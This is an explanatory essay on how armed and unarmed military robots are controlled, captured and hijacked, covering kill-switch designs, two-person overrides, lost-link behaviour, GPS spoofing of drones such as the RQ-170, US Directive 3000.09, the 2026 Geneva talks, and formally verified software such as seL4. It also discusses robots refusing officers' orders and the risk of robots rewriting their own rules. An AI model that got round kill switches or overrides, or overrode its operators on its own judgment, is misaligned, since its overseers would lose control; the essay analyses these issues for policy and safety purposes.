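In the summer of 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions. It used some of this equipment to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces, and the United States began air strikes against weapons it had supplied. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of internet law at Harvard, argued in the Scientific American essay *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (2014) that it was time to consider building in a way to disable such equipment remotely. He pointed out that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple introduced a kill switch.

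The simplest mechanism he proposed was an expiry date, after which the weapon would work only if it received a coded renewal from a satellite. Renewals would arrive routinely. If someone stole the weapon, the owner would stop the renewals and would not need to send a shutdown command.

If a weapon works until it receives a kill command, a captor can keep it working by jamming the signal. Jamming does not help the captor if the weapon stops working without a renewal, but an enemy can jam the renewal signal to disable weapons still in their owner's hands. A longer renewal period makes the owner less vulnerable to this but gives a thief more time to use the weapon. With renewals every 30 days, a thief would have about 15 days of use on average. With daily renewals the average would be 12 hours, but an army unit that lost contact for a day would lose the use of all its robots.

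Readers criticised the idea in comments on *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. The comments are unvetted and mostly pseudonymous, but several of the arguments hold up regardless of who made them. One reader considered a suggestion, cited by Zittrain, that anti-aircraft missiles should check their position by satellite and work only in one region. If a missile shuts down when it loses the satellite signal, an enemy can disable it by jamming, but if it keeps working, a thief can use it anywhere. The same reader asked what would power a missile's expiry clock during years in a bunker with the battery removed. This is less of a problem for a robot whose crew charges it regularly.

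Other readers expected captors to bypass any switch given enough time with the weapon, so it would surprise them only once. One reader thought a kill switch could work only in weapons that depend heavily on software, such as the F-35 fighter. A robot nearly fits that description, except for its gun. Some readers said that soldiers would stop trusting a weapon that might refuse to fire, and that armies already have a policy of destroying equipment before the enemy can take it. That policy depends on someone being there to carry it out, and often nobody is with the robot. Building in a self-destruct device raises legal problems of its own.

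An imperfect kill switch can still be useful. In the invented example, lowering the chance of hostile reuse from 0.4 to 0.25 would reverse the result. A switch that delayed captors for a few weeks, or made some of them give up, might lower the chance that much.

The signals must also reach the weapon. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, an interviewer pointed out that battlefields rarely have the mobile phone masts and internet connections that a phone's kill switch relies on. Zittrain replied that some military hardware, such as remotely piloted drones, already communicates with a distant base, and that the technology for controlling drones securely might work here too. This is a good answer for a remote-controlled robot with a working link, but a weaker one for an autonomous robot built to operate without a link.

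Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. If the country that received the weapons held it, the Iraqi government could have disabled what ISIS took. If the supplier held it, weapons would become more like a service than a product, and he expected many buyers to go elsewhere. Buyers would have good reason to do so, because the supplier could disable their armies in the middle of a war. He also considered giving the switch to the United Nations Security Council, but conceded that in most cases a member would veto its use.

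He worried most that a switch might work when it should not, for example because an enemy had hacked it. He also warned that confidence in kill switches could lead to more arms transfers, which would leave the world worse off if the switches proved easy to bypass. Robots carry a similar risk, since an army that trusts its kill switch may send robots where it would not otherwise risk losing them.

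### Overrides and refused orders

A code can't stop a rogue officer who has a valid one. Nuclear forces guard against this by dividing authority so that nobody can act alone. Arkin's override followed the same principle by requiring two people to force an attack but only one to stop it. The two-person rule would be harder to maintain in an ordinary army unit. A platoon under fire may have only one officer present, and the second person may be a subordinate used to obeying that officer. If soldiers use the procedure several times a week, they will also be tempted to share their codes.

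Kill switches can be abused in the same way. An insider who can turn off every robot at once can leave soldiers without cover. An army could limit the damage by letting one person stop a single robot but requiring several people to stop the whole fleet.

If the override fails to keep a rogue officer out, the robot may still refuse the officer's order. Lin and colleagues saw this as an advantage of robots. They wrote that a properly programmed robot would refuse rules of engagement that violated the laws of war, whereas soldiers learn to follow all orders without fail. This exaggerates the obedience of soldiers, who have a duty to disobey plainly criminal orders. Elsewhere in the same report, they wrote that a properly programmed robot could disobey an order only by mistake, never intentionally. The two statements are consistent only if the laws of war count as standing orders that outrank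 the commander's. In that case, the robot refuses because it is obeying its standing orders, and anyone who can rewrite them can also stop it from refusing.

Lin and colleagues also worried that if armies allowed robots to refuse orders, human soldiers might claim more freedom to do the same, for better or worse. A refusal causes fewer problems if it binds only the robot. In their example of the house with children inside, the officer could still send soldiers to look, or attack by other means and take responsibility for it. The refusal would delay her, and the delay could be deadly if insurgents in the house were firing at her soldiers, which is when an army would most want an override. An enemy who knows when the robot will refuse could exploit this by keeping children in the house or bringing them along to capture the robot.

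### Rules that learning cannot rewrite

Lin and colleagues wanted robots to learn from experience, because programmers cannot foresee every situation, but they also wanted to limit what a robot could change about itself. They proposed a program in which one part revises itself as the robot learns, and another part, which learning cannot overwrite, contains the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot could find better ways to achieve its goals but could not choose new goals. They called this a "slave morality", and used "rampancy" for the danger that a robot might rewrite its most basic rules. Fixed goals would also keep responsibility with the commander, who chose to use the robot as a tool.

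A robot that had lost parts to thieves on the road could learn to back away sooner or to call for help when it saw a truck, but it could not learn a new rule that allowed it to shoot people who approach at dusk. However, it might learn to classify such people as attackers, and the original rule would then let it fire. Designers would therefore also have to control how learning affects the categories the rules depend on, such as "civilian" and "attacker", but the proposal does not say how.

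The separation protects the rules from the robot's own learning but not from anyone who can load new rules of engagement. Lin and colleagues treated reprogramming after capture as a serious risk and a reason not to deploy a robot that a captor could make break its rules. They did not say how difficult reprogramming would have to be before deployment became acceptable. A coded lock would help if the robot accepted only rules with a valid digital signature and locked its gun when it detected any other change. But soldiers who found a dangerous error in the rules during a battle would also need the code to correct it.

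## 2009 onward: Drones lost to adversaries and the rules governments wrote

Lin, Bekey and Abney discussed hijacking and capture mostly as future dangers, but real cases soon followed. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 commercial software to watch live video from American Predator drones. Troops had found recordings on the laptop of a Shiite fighter they detained in 2008, and more on other laptops the next year. The drones' video was not encrypted. Officials told the newspaper that the Pentagon had known about this weakness since the Bosnian war of the 1990s but had assumed local opponents would not know how to exploit it.

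The militants had only intercepted the drones' video. Officials had no evidence that anyone had steered the aircraft or disturbed their flights, and neither the drones nor their owners used force over the interception. The video might warn the militants that they were being watched. Encrypting it would not have made any drone more likely to shoot, so here protection did not conflict with restraint. But encryption would have been a practical burden, because every soldier and ally who relied on the video would have needed equipment to decode it.

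### The RQ-170 in Iran

On 4 December 2011, Iranian media reported that the country's forces had brought down an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. The NATO command in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed American drone over western Afghanistan the week before. Iranian television then showed a largely intact aircraft, and President Obama said he had asked for it back.

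Iran and the United States disagree about how the drone came down. The first Iranian reports said that Iran had shot it down, but later ones credited an electronic attack. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut the drone's link and fed it false position data, so that it landed in Iran as if at its own base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published evidence that settles the question. The aircraft's condition makes a missile hit unlikely, but is consistent with either a guided landing or a gentle crash after a fault.

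The drone was unarmed. According to American press reports, officials considered sending a team to recover or destroy it, or bombing it, but decided against both because Iran might have treated either as an act of war.

Iran said it had extracted data from the captured RQ-170, a claim outsiders cannot check. It displayed a copy of the aircraft in 2014. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israeli officers said the drone's design came from the RQ-170, and the Israeli military later said it had carried explosives. If both statements are correct, Iran used the design of an unarmed reconnaissance drone to build a weapon, the kind of copying Lin and colleagues had expected.

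### The Texas spoofing demonstration

In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his team from the University of Texas at Austin showed that false navigation signals could move a drone. They ran the test at White Sands in New Mexico for the US Department of Homeland Security. The researchers sent false satellite signals from more than half a kilometre away to a small helicopter drone as it hovered. Its autopilot calculated that the drone was rising and brought it down to compensate. A safety pilot took over before it hit the ground.

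The researchers gained partial control of the drone's movement by changing its estimate of its own position, without tampering with its software or sending it a command. This makes the Iranian engineer's story more plausible, but is weak evidence that it is true. The Texas drone used civilian signals, while military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate. Making a hovering helicopter sink is also easier than guiding a jet to a landing in another country.

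If an armed robot's position data were false, Arkin's governor could also approve an attack outside the permitted zone, even if it applied its zone check correctly.

### Seizures at sea

On 15 December 2016 the crew of the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was about to collect two underwater gliders off the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the Bowditch launched a small boat, whose crew took one of the gliders. The Americans demanded it back by radio and did not shoot. The Pentagon said the glider cost about $150,000 and collected unclassified data such as salinity and temperature. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep it from endangering ships. China returned the glider after five days, which was long enough to examine it. The public does not know what the Chinese navy learned.

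Iran seized Saildrones, which are unarmed, wind-powered surface vessels, twice in 2022. In late August, an Iranian support ship towed one in the Persian Gulf and released it about four hours later, after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Days later, an Iranian warship lifted two more out of the Red Sea and kept them overnight while two American destroyers stood by. Iran called the vessels a hazard to shipping. The US Navy said that they held no sensitive information and that cameras were missing when it got them back.

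None of these vessels could fight or outrun a ship. In 2022 their owners had armed ships close by but did not fire, and recovered the vessels by keeping those ships nearby and negotiating. President Trump also held back in June 2019 after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. He said he had called off air strikes after learning that they might kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

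These decisions support Arkin's view that a robot is not worth a life, at least in peacetime, when the owner also wants to avoid a war. They are weaker evidence of how an army at war would treat an armed robot full of secret equipment. The Navy could be patient partly because it had put little of value on the Saildrones. Keeping sensitive material off exposed robots is a form of hardening that requires no force, but it is harder to do with a robot whose main component is a gun.

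### Lost-link behaviour

A remote-controlled robot can lose contact because of a hill, a broken antenna or an enemy jammer. Its onboard controller checks for regular messages from the operator's station. If none arrives for a set time, the controller treats the link as lost and starts a plan that the crew loaded before the mission. An aircraft may climb to regain the signal, fly to a safe point, circle there and eventually return to land. A ground robot often stops. An underwater glider spends most of its time out of contact, so a few hours of silence need not change its behaviour.

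Plans for a lost control link can fail without any enemy action. In September 2009 American operators lost control of a Reaper, a drone that can carry missiles, as it headed out of Afghan airspace. The Air Force sent a crewed fighter to shoot it down. In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link in Maryland and, because of a software fault, did not follow its return procedure. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. Many machines have no useful plan. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes most current unmanned systems as scrap that falls or drifts off course once the link is lost.

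Stopping, landing and returning home are the cautious choices because a robot that does them is unlikely to hurt anyone while nobody is supervising it. But an adversary who can jam the link can also trigger them. Each alternative gives the adversary something different:

| Behaviour after losing contact | Main benefit | What an adversary can gain by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or land | The robot cannot stray | A stationary robot, possibly close to the captors |
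| Wait or circle | Contact may return | Time, until the battery or fuel runs out |
| Return home | The owner may recover the robot | An end to the mission, and a route that may be predictable |
| Continue the mission with weapons locked | Jamming no longer stops useful work | Relief from the robot's fire |
| Continue the mission, including attacks | Jamming does not protect the target | Little directly, but nobody can call off a mistaken attack |
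| Erase data or disable itself | The captor gets less use from the robot | The loss of a working robot to its owner |

Unlike a hill, an adversary can choose where to cut the robot's link. If the robot on the road stops whenever it loses contact, captors can wait until it passes their truck and then start jamming. Returning home makes capture harder, but only if the robot knows its own location. An adversary who combines jamming with spoofing may send it to a place it mistakes for home, which is what the Iranian engineer said had happened to the RQ-170. Even without spoofing, someone who jams every patrol can keep the robot from ever finishing one.

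An enemy gains much less by jamming a robot that carries on with its mission after losing its link. This is fairly safe if the robot measures water temperature, but if it is armed, the operator can no longer stop an attack when a bus arrives or a fighter surrenders. A designer can reduce the problem by treating movement and weapons separately, so that a robot without a link keeps driving or heads home but locks its gun. Captors may still block the road, and soldiers counting on covering fire will not get it. The owner accepts a higher chance of losing the robot so that it does not choose whom to shoot.

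Whether a robot should stop when it loses its link also depends on how often the enemy causes the loss. In a mountain region with little fighting, most failures will be accidental, and a stopped robot will usually still be there when its crew arrives. Where jamming is routine, as it later became in Ukraine, stopping after every lost link would leave robots scattered around the battlefield.

### Directive 3000.09 on lost communications

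Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, covers firing after a lost link but leaves movement to the designers. Under a clause dating from 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform whose communications fail or degrade must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. The operator of the robot on the road at dusk has selected nobody, so captors who jam the link do not give the robot permission to shoot them, even though the army may lose it.

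The clause still allows the robot to finish an attack on a target the operator chose before the link failed. The operator may have chosen an empty truck that children have since climbed into. Another requirement reduces this danger. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else break off or request input from the operator. A robot without a link cannot request input, so it should break off at those limits. It may not detect that it has reached them if someone is spoofing its position.

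The clause also does not cover autonomous weapons, which by definition select targets without an operator. Such a weapon could keep selecting targets after losing contact if senior officials had approved it for that use. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policies, says the directive requires that people be able to intervene when a weapon starts to act in unintended ways. An operator whose link has failed cannot intervene, so the limits set beforehand have to restrain the weapon instead.

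The directive addresses both restraint and protection in a single requirement that designers make weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or let unauthorised parties take control. The 2012 edition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, defined an unintended engagement as force that damages people or objects the operators "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations". The definition also covered collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

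A hijacker who turns a robot's gun on its own side would therefore cause both kinds of failure, so preventing the hijacking serves both aims. A deliberate massacre on an officer's orders fits the definition of an unintended engagement less well, because the officer intended it. The law of war forbids it, as does the directive's separate requirement that people use these weapons lawfully. An unarmed robot that drives itself to a captor causes no engagement, but its owners have lost control of it. The instruction to "minimise" applies equally to both kinds of failure, and the directive gives no rule for trading one against the other.

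The 2023 revision did address robots that defend themselves. Senior officials must normally approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The revision exempted human-supervised systems that protect deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels, provided they select only materiel, meaning equipment, as targets. A supervised system that shoots down drones attacking an armed vessel would thus not need senior approval. Systems that select people as targets would not qualify, and a boat carrying a boarding party is harder to classify because it is equipment with people aboard.

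The directive comes closest to a compromise between the aims by making it easier to approve a robot that defends itself against machines than one that defends itself against people. It does not forbid the second kind. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said in a briefing reported by Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology work. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

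### The directive's status in late 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on 3 September. The memorandum also requires the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to review the directive every year, which CSIS described as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Tan still treated the update as pending in late July, and no new version appears to have been made public by December. The 2023 edition is therefore the latest known version, although the Pentagon could have issued a revision without announcing it.

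The memorandum goes further than the directive on protection. It requires that no company or adversary be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could not, for example, secretly keep a kill switch in a robot it had sold, or switch the robot off because it disapproved of how the army was using it. For the army, a supplier's ethical veto has the same effect as an enemy's sabotage, because the robot stops working when soldiers need it.

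The memorandum still requires AI systems to follow the law and remain controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action. But it puts the power to restrain them inside the government. This protects soldiers from an unreliable supplier, but it also means that nobody outside the chain of command can stop an unlawful use.

Some changes to American policy would move the decision further from the robot's operator. In April 2026, American commanders approved a revised targeting doctrine, which NDTV quoted as saying that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine cites speed and adversaries' progress as the reasons, and also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

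CSIS wanted the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. This would also make sense for protection against hijacking, because an adversary who took over that software could misuse every drone it controls, even though a review of each drone might find it secure.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put one part of the directive into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could not rewrite this requirement on its own once it was in a statute, as it can now in the directive. The phrase is loose enough that an army could satisfy it by having a person approve each shot or by having a commander set limits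 before the mission.

### UN principles and the 2026 review conference

Countries have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, the risk that terrorist groups will acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation.

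The principle requires only that states consider these risks, without setting a level of security or identifying any weapon as too easy to steal. Another principle restates that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that law binds states whether or not they accept the principles. This gives a partial ranking, because a state must obey the rule of distinction but only has to consider spoofing. It therefore cannot defend an attack on civilians by pointing out that the robot was at risk of capture.

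That settles the clearest conflict, but neither the principles nor the American directive sets a general priority between restraint and protection. When several responses are lawful, the choice is left to the owner. An army must therefore decide for itself whether to accept a higher risk of capture in order to wait longer before shooting at an armed man, and whether a robot that has lost its link should stop or carry on.

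Governments had a chance to write firmer rules at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that around 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

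Diplomats argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. Russia's procedural objections had earlier led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The instrument could be a binding protocol or a non-binding text, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

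More states support negotiating an instrument of some kind. In October, 163 had backed a resolution calling for one in a UN General Assembly committee. Fewer pressed for binding rules in Geneva, which suggests that some of the 163 would accept less, although not every UN member belongs to the convention. Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though jamming gives it strong military reasons to want robots that can work without a link.

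### The argument for prohibition

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Its main concern is that users cannot foresee and limit what such weapons will do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Hijacking and capture strengthen both positions. If a weapon's makers cannot predict its effects, false signals make those effects even harder to predict.

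The UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, Anews reported. Someone who captures a remote-controlled gun needs a working control station and an operator to use it, while an autonomous weapon may need only to be switched on if its locks fail. If a state never builds such weapons, others can't capture them from it or copy its designs.

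Under a prohibition of this kind, the robot on the road could not select the four villagers as targets by itself, no matter how valuable it was or how high its software rated the chance that they had come to steal it. A person could still order it to shoot if the law allowed, but with the link cut it would have to hold its fire. Its protection would have to come from locks, data erasure, an escape route or nearby soldiers.

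One weakness of the argument is that armed groups do not sign treaties and can build weapons from commercial parts. Experience with landmines suggests a ban could still help. After most states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, many destroyed their stocks and legal trade nearly ended, but armed groups kept making improvised mines. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might leave fewer professionally built machines to capture without ending homemade ones.

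Strict human control also depends on a link that an adversary can jam or try to hijack. The risk of hijacking is a reason to rely less on remote control, even though the risk of armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons is a reason to build fewer of them. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a weapon that stops firing when its link is jammed kills nobody, and that states should accept losing some robots. But soldiers who depend on the weapon for cover have reason to object.

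### The reply of states that oppose a treaty

States that resist a binding treaty mostly argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. An army that uses a robot to attack civilians, or uses one it cannot aim at a lawful target, breaks the law today. Russia has argued on these grounds that the talks have shown no need for new binding rules. This argument is strongest for plainly unlawful attacks. It helps less in deciding how well an army must secure a robot before deploying it, because the law of war contains no specific standard for resistance to hacking or capture.

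The United States has also argued that autonomy can save civilians. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it pointed to munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, leaving less for civilians to stumble on. This also leaves less for a captor to reuse. The paper also listed robots that reduce the need for immediate fire in self-defence, since a commander can send a machine forward and wait to learn whether a threat is real. Arkin had already made this argument about robots that need not survive, and it holds only if an army is prepared to lose the robot while it waits.

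Opponents also fear that a treaty would bind the states that keep it and leave their enemies free. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone needs permission to fire may depend on a software setting that its owner can change after an inspection. This is a real difficulty, but it applies to any rule about how a robot decides to fire, including the lost-communications clause that the United States already imposes on itself.

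## 2012–2018: Whether ethical software makes a robot easier to hack

Arkin's design left open how to keep a robot's software intact. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argued that ethical software would itself make this harder. Most critics of Arkin doubted that the technology would ever be good enough. Klincewicz assumed that it would be, and reasoned as follows:

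1. To act lawfully in an open setting such as a town, a robot must work out which facts matter.
2. Software that can do this will be enormously complex.
3. More complex software has more flaws.
4. Attackers can use those flaws to take control of the robot.
5. Hijacked robots would do more harm than lawful robots would prevent.

He concluded that armies should never deploy such robots. He also thought the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons made two incompatible demands, because a robot reliable enough to avoid unintended attacks would need software too complex to secure against tampering.

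### The frame problem

The frame problem is the difficulty of telling which facts matter to a decision without examining all of them. Klincewicz explained it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too and destroys both the robot and the battery. Engineers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its actions before it moves. The bomb explodes just after this robot has deduced that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next robot can separate relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

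People rarely have trouble telling which details matter. A soldier on the road at dusk would notice a truck parked behind the four villagers and ignore the colour of their shirts, unless it suggested a uniform. No programmer can list everything that might matter. Klincewicz thought that a robot with Arkin's governor would therefore either act rashly or do nothing. It would also have to turn raw sensor data into concepts such as "convoy" and "hospital", which he called the representation problem. In Arkin's convoy test, the simulated aircraft had those facts from the start. Schieman, in the journal Existenz, likewise argued that following laws is far more demanding than it looks, partly because it requires reasoning about a situation as a whole.

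This is a good argument against expecting a robot to judge lawfulness as a person does, but it is weaker against a robot that only has to hold its fire. Dennett's slow robots fail because a bomb is about to go off, whereas an armed robot does not shoot anyone while it is still calculating. Arkin's governor blocks every attack unless it finds an obligation to carry out that attack. The frame problem returns once there is such an obligation, because an enemy convoy may be carrying prisoners and the robot may have no rule for that. Arkin's proposal to start with a few easily recognised situations would avoid much of this difficulty.

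### Where the complexity comes from

Klincewicz expected lawful robots to need many search programs, each for a different kind of situation, such as a hostage-taking or a fight in a dense forest. He did not consider machine learning in any detail. Engineers have since turned mostly to trained neural networks, which pick out features of a scene without anyone listing them. The code that runs a network can be fairly short, because most of the complexity lies in numbers set during training. Counting programming errors is therefore a poor way to judge how secure the network is, and an attacker may be able to deceive it through its sensors without finding a programming error. The network also depends on ordinary software tools, and Neupane and colleagues warn that flaws in those tools can carry over into the finished robot.

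A robot that chooses its own targets needs most of this software even if its designers ignore ethics, since it has to recognise a tank before it can attack one. Simpler machines can be hijacked too. Neupane and colleagues describe how hackers took remote control of a moving Jeep Cherokee in 2015, which led the manufacturer to recall 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had no ethical software, and the weakness they identify was that it did not check where new software came from. Klincewicz's own examples do not fit his argument well either. The Predator video was unencrypted, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how Iran had obtained the RQ-170.

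Research does support his claim that complicated programs tend to have more bugs. But a hijacker needs only one useful flaw, so what each flaw gives access to matters more than how many there are. Suppose that a robot's software has 100 exploitable flaws and that ethical software adds five (both figures are invented). If any of the original 100 lets an attacker fire the gun, the extra five make little difference. If none of the 105 does, the robot may be fairly safe despite its complexity.

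Klincewicz expected firewalls to fail against professional military hackers. Cutting off all communication would make a robot hard to hijack, but nobody could then call it back, so such a robot would suit only predictable places such as open desert or sea. Even there, the robot might need satellite signals to find its position. He did not discuss another defence, proving that the most important parts of the software had no exploitable flaws.

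### The HACMS experiments

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had been working on such proofs since 2012 through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the research on drones (Bellamy, 2016). The programme used formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks only some of them.

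A red team of professional hackers working for the programme attacked the vehicles before and after the researchers rebuilt them. *The HACMS program* (2017), by the programme's managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, describes most of the tests below, and DARPA's *HACMS* covers the flight with pilots aboard.

| Target | Red team's access | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | The vehicles, their documents and source code | Six weeks | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
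| Rebuilt quadcopter | Documents and source code, with remote attacks only | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Rebuilt quadcopter and Little Bird helicopter | The same, plus administrator rights in one part of the mission computer | Six weeks | No remote break-in and no escape from that part |
| Little Bird in flight with two pilots | A foothold in one part of the computer | During flight | No escape from that part |

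In the first round, the red team took over the hobby quadcopter in mid-air and shut out its operator. Fisher and colleagues suspected that its manufacturer had cared more about ensuring that someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out, which favors the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message reaching it would eventually affect the motors. A jammer could still keep messages from reaching the aircraft.

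For the next round they added a camera program running on Linux, a large, unverified operating system, because real aircraft contain plenty of such software. Boeing engineers arranged the software in a similar way on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The red team could now run any program it liked in the Linux part. In one test it attacked the quadcopter from inside in flight, and destroyed the camera program but nothing that the aircraft needed to fly. The Little Bird's pilots noticed no difference in how it handled.

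Few enemies would have a robot's source code and some access to its computer, so these results are strong evidence of protection against remote hijacking. They do not show that a foreign intelligence service would fail after several years of trying. DARPA reports that later attempts on the quadcopter, including a public challenge at the DEF CON hacker conference, also failed, but it is describing its own programme. The tests excluded physical attacks and assumed the hardware worked correctly, so they are not evidence of protection against capture.

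### How a small kernel contains a large program

The seL4 microkernel prevented the red team from leaving the Linux part. A kernel is the core program of an operating system and has complete control of the computer. A microkernel is a kernel reduced to the bare minimum. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers proved that the code meets its specification.

seL4 gives each program its own area of memory and keeps a record of what the program may use. If the camera program tries to reach the flight controls without permission, the kernel blocks it. An attacker who takes over the camera program gains that program's permissions and no others, whether it has one flaw or a thousand. This breaks the link that Klincewicz drew between complexity and hijacking, because flaws in the complex part no longer endanger the rest.

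A small kernel does not by itself make a system secure. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, pointed out that systems built on the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx had critical vulnerabilities. Those kernels lacked seL4's proof.

In the last phase of HACMS, the engineers gave the Little Bird a geofence, a program that overrides the others to keep the helicopter inside a permitted area. They proved the geofence correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software, and a camera arrived with more already installed. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave the permitted area.

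### What the proofs leave out

A proof shows only that software meets its specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a secure communication program that combined the inputs to its encryption keys in the wrong order. The program passed every proof because nobody had specified the order, and the mistake was discovered only when it exchanged encrypted data with an independently written program. Similarly, engineers could prove a geofence correct and then load the wrong map.

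The proof also does not cover whether the information the software receives is accurate. If a proven geofence relied on false navigation signals like those in the Texas test, it would keep a robot inside the wrong area.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. Testers of CompCert, a verified compiler that translates source code into machine code, found some errors in a part that the proof did not cover and others in its model of the hardware. seL4 has a proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets, but Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says this does not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations.

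Learned components are the hardest to verify. Engineers can prove that a program carries out a neural network's arithmetic correctly, but not that a figure the network labels a fighter is one, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a fighter looks like on camera. A robot built entirely from parts proven correct could still behave unexpectedly as a whole, a problem Anjana Rajan raised in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

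### Proving an ethical module

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to prove properties of a robot's ethical choices. They started from a module that Winfield and colleagues had built for small wheeled robots. The robot had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, but it could also save people walking towards the hole by blocking their path. The module simulated each possible action and scored the result for everyone involved, with 0 for being safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

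In the original experiments, other small robots played the humans. The robot saved a lone "human" every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the module with a strict order of priority. For a set of possible actions A, it keeps an action a only if

S_h(a) ≤ S_h(b) for every other action b in A

where S_h(a) is the total severity of what the module predicts will happen to the humans. It then applies the same test to the remaining actions, this time counting harm to the robot. Harm to the robot can therefore only break a tie between actions that are equally good for the humans.

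Dennis and colleagues verified the module with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a system can reach. This works only if the number of states is finite, so they replaced the real floor with a five-by-five grid. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, but not that the humans were always safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. One of the two humans never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72%. The researchers could prove the narrower claim that if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it would never come to believe that the person had fallen in.

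They also checked the module by itself, with four abstract actions that could each have any combination of four bad outcomes, giving 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 combinations. The module never chose an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole unless it predicted the same for every other action. The check proves this for every combination of predictions, but it doesn't cover whether the predictions are accurate. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop walking, the module may let them fall without breaking this rule.

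The rules were simple partly because model checking is practical only with a small model of the world, and partly because this was a first prototype, built in less than a week. The module looked only one action ahead and rated each outcome as equally severe whatever the context, and people had to set its priorities beforehand. Dennis and colleagues gave the example that their rules could not allow a robot to come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction, which applies directly to the robot on the road.

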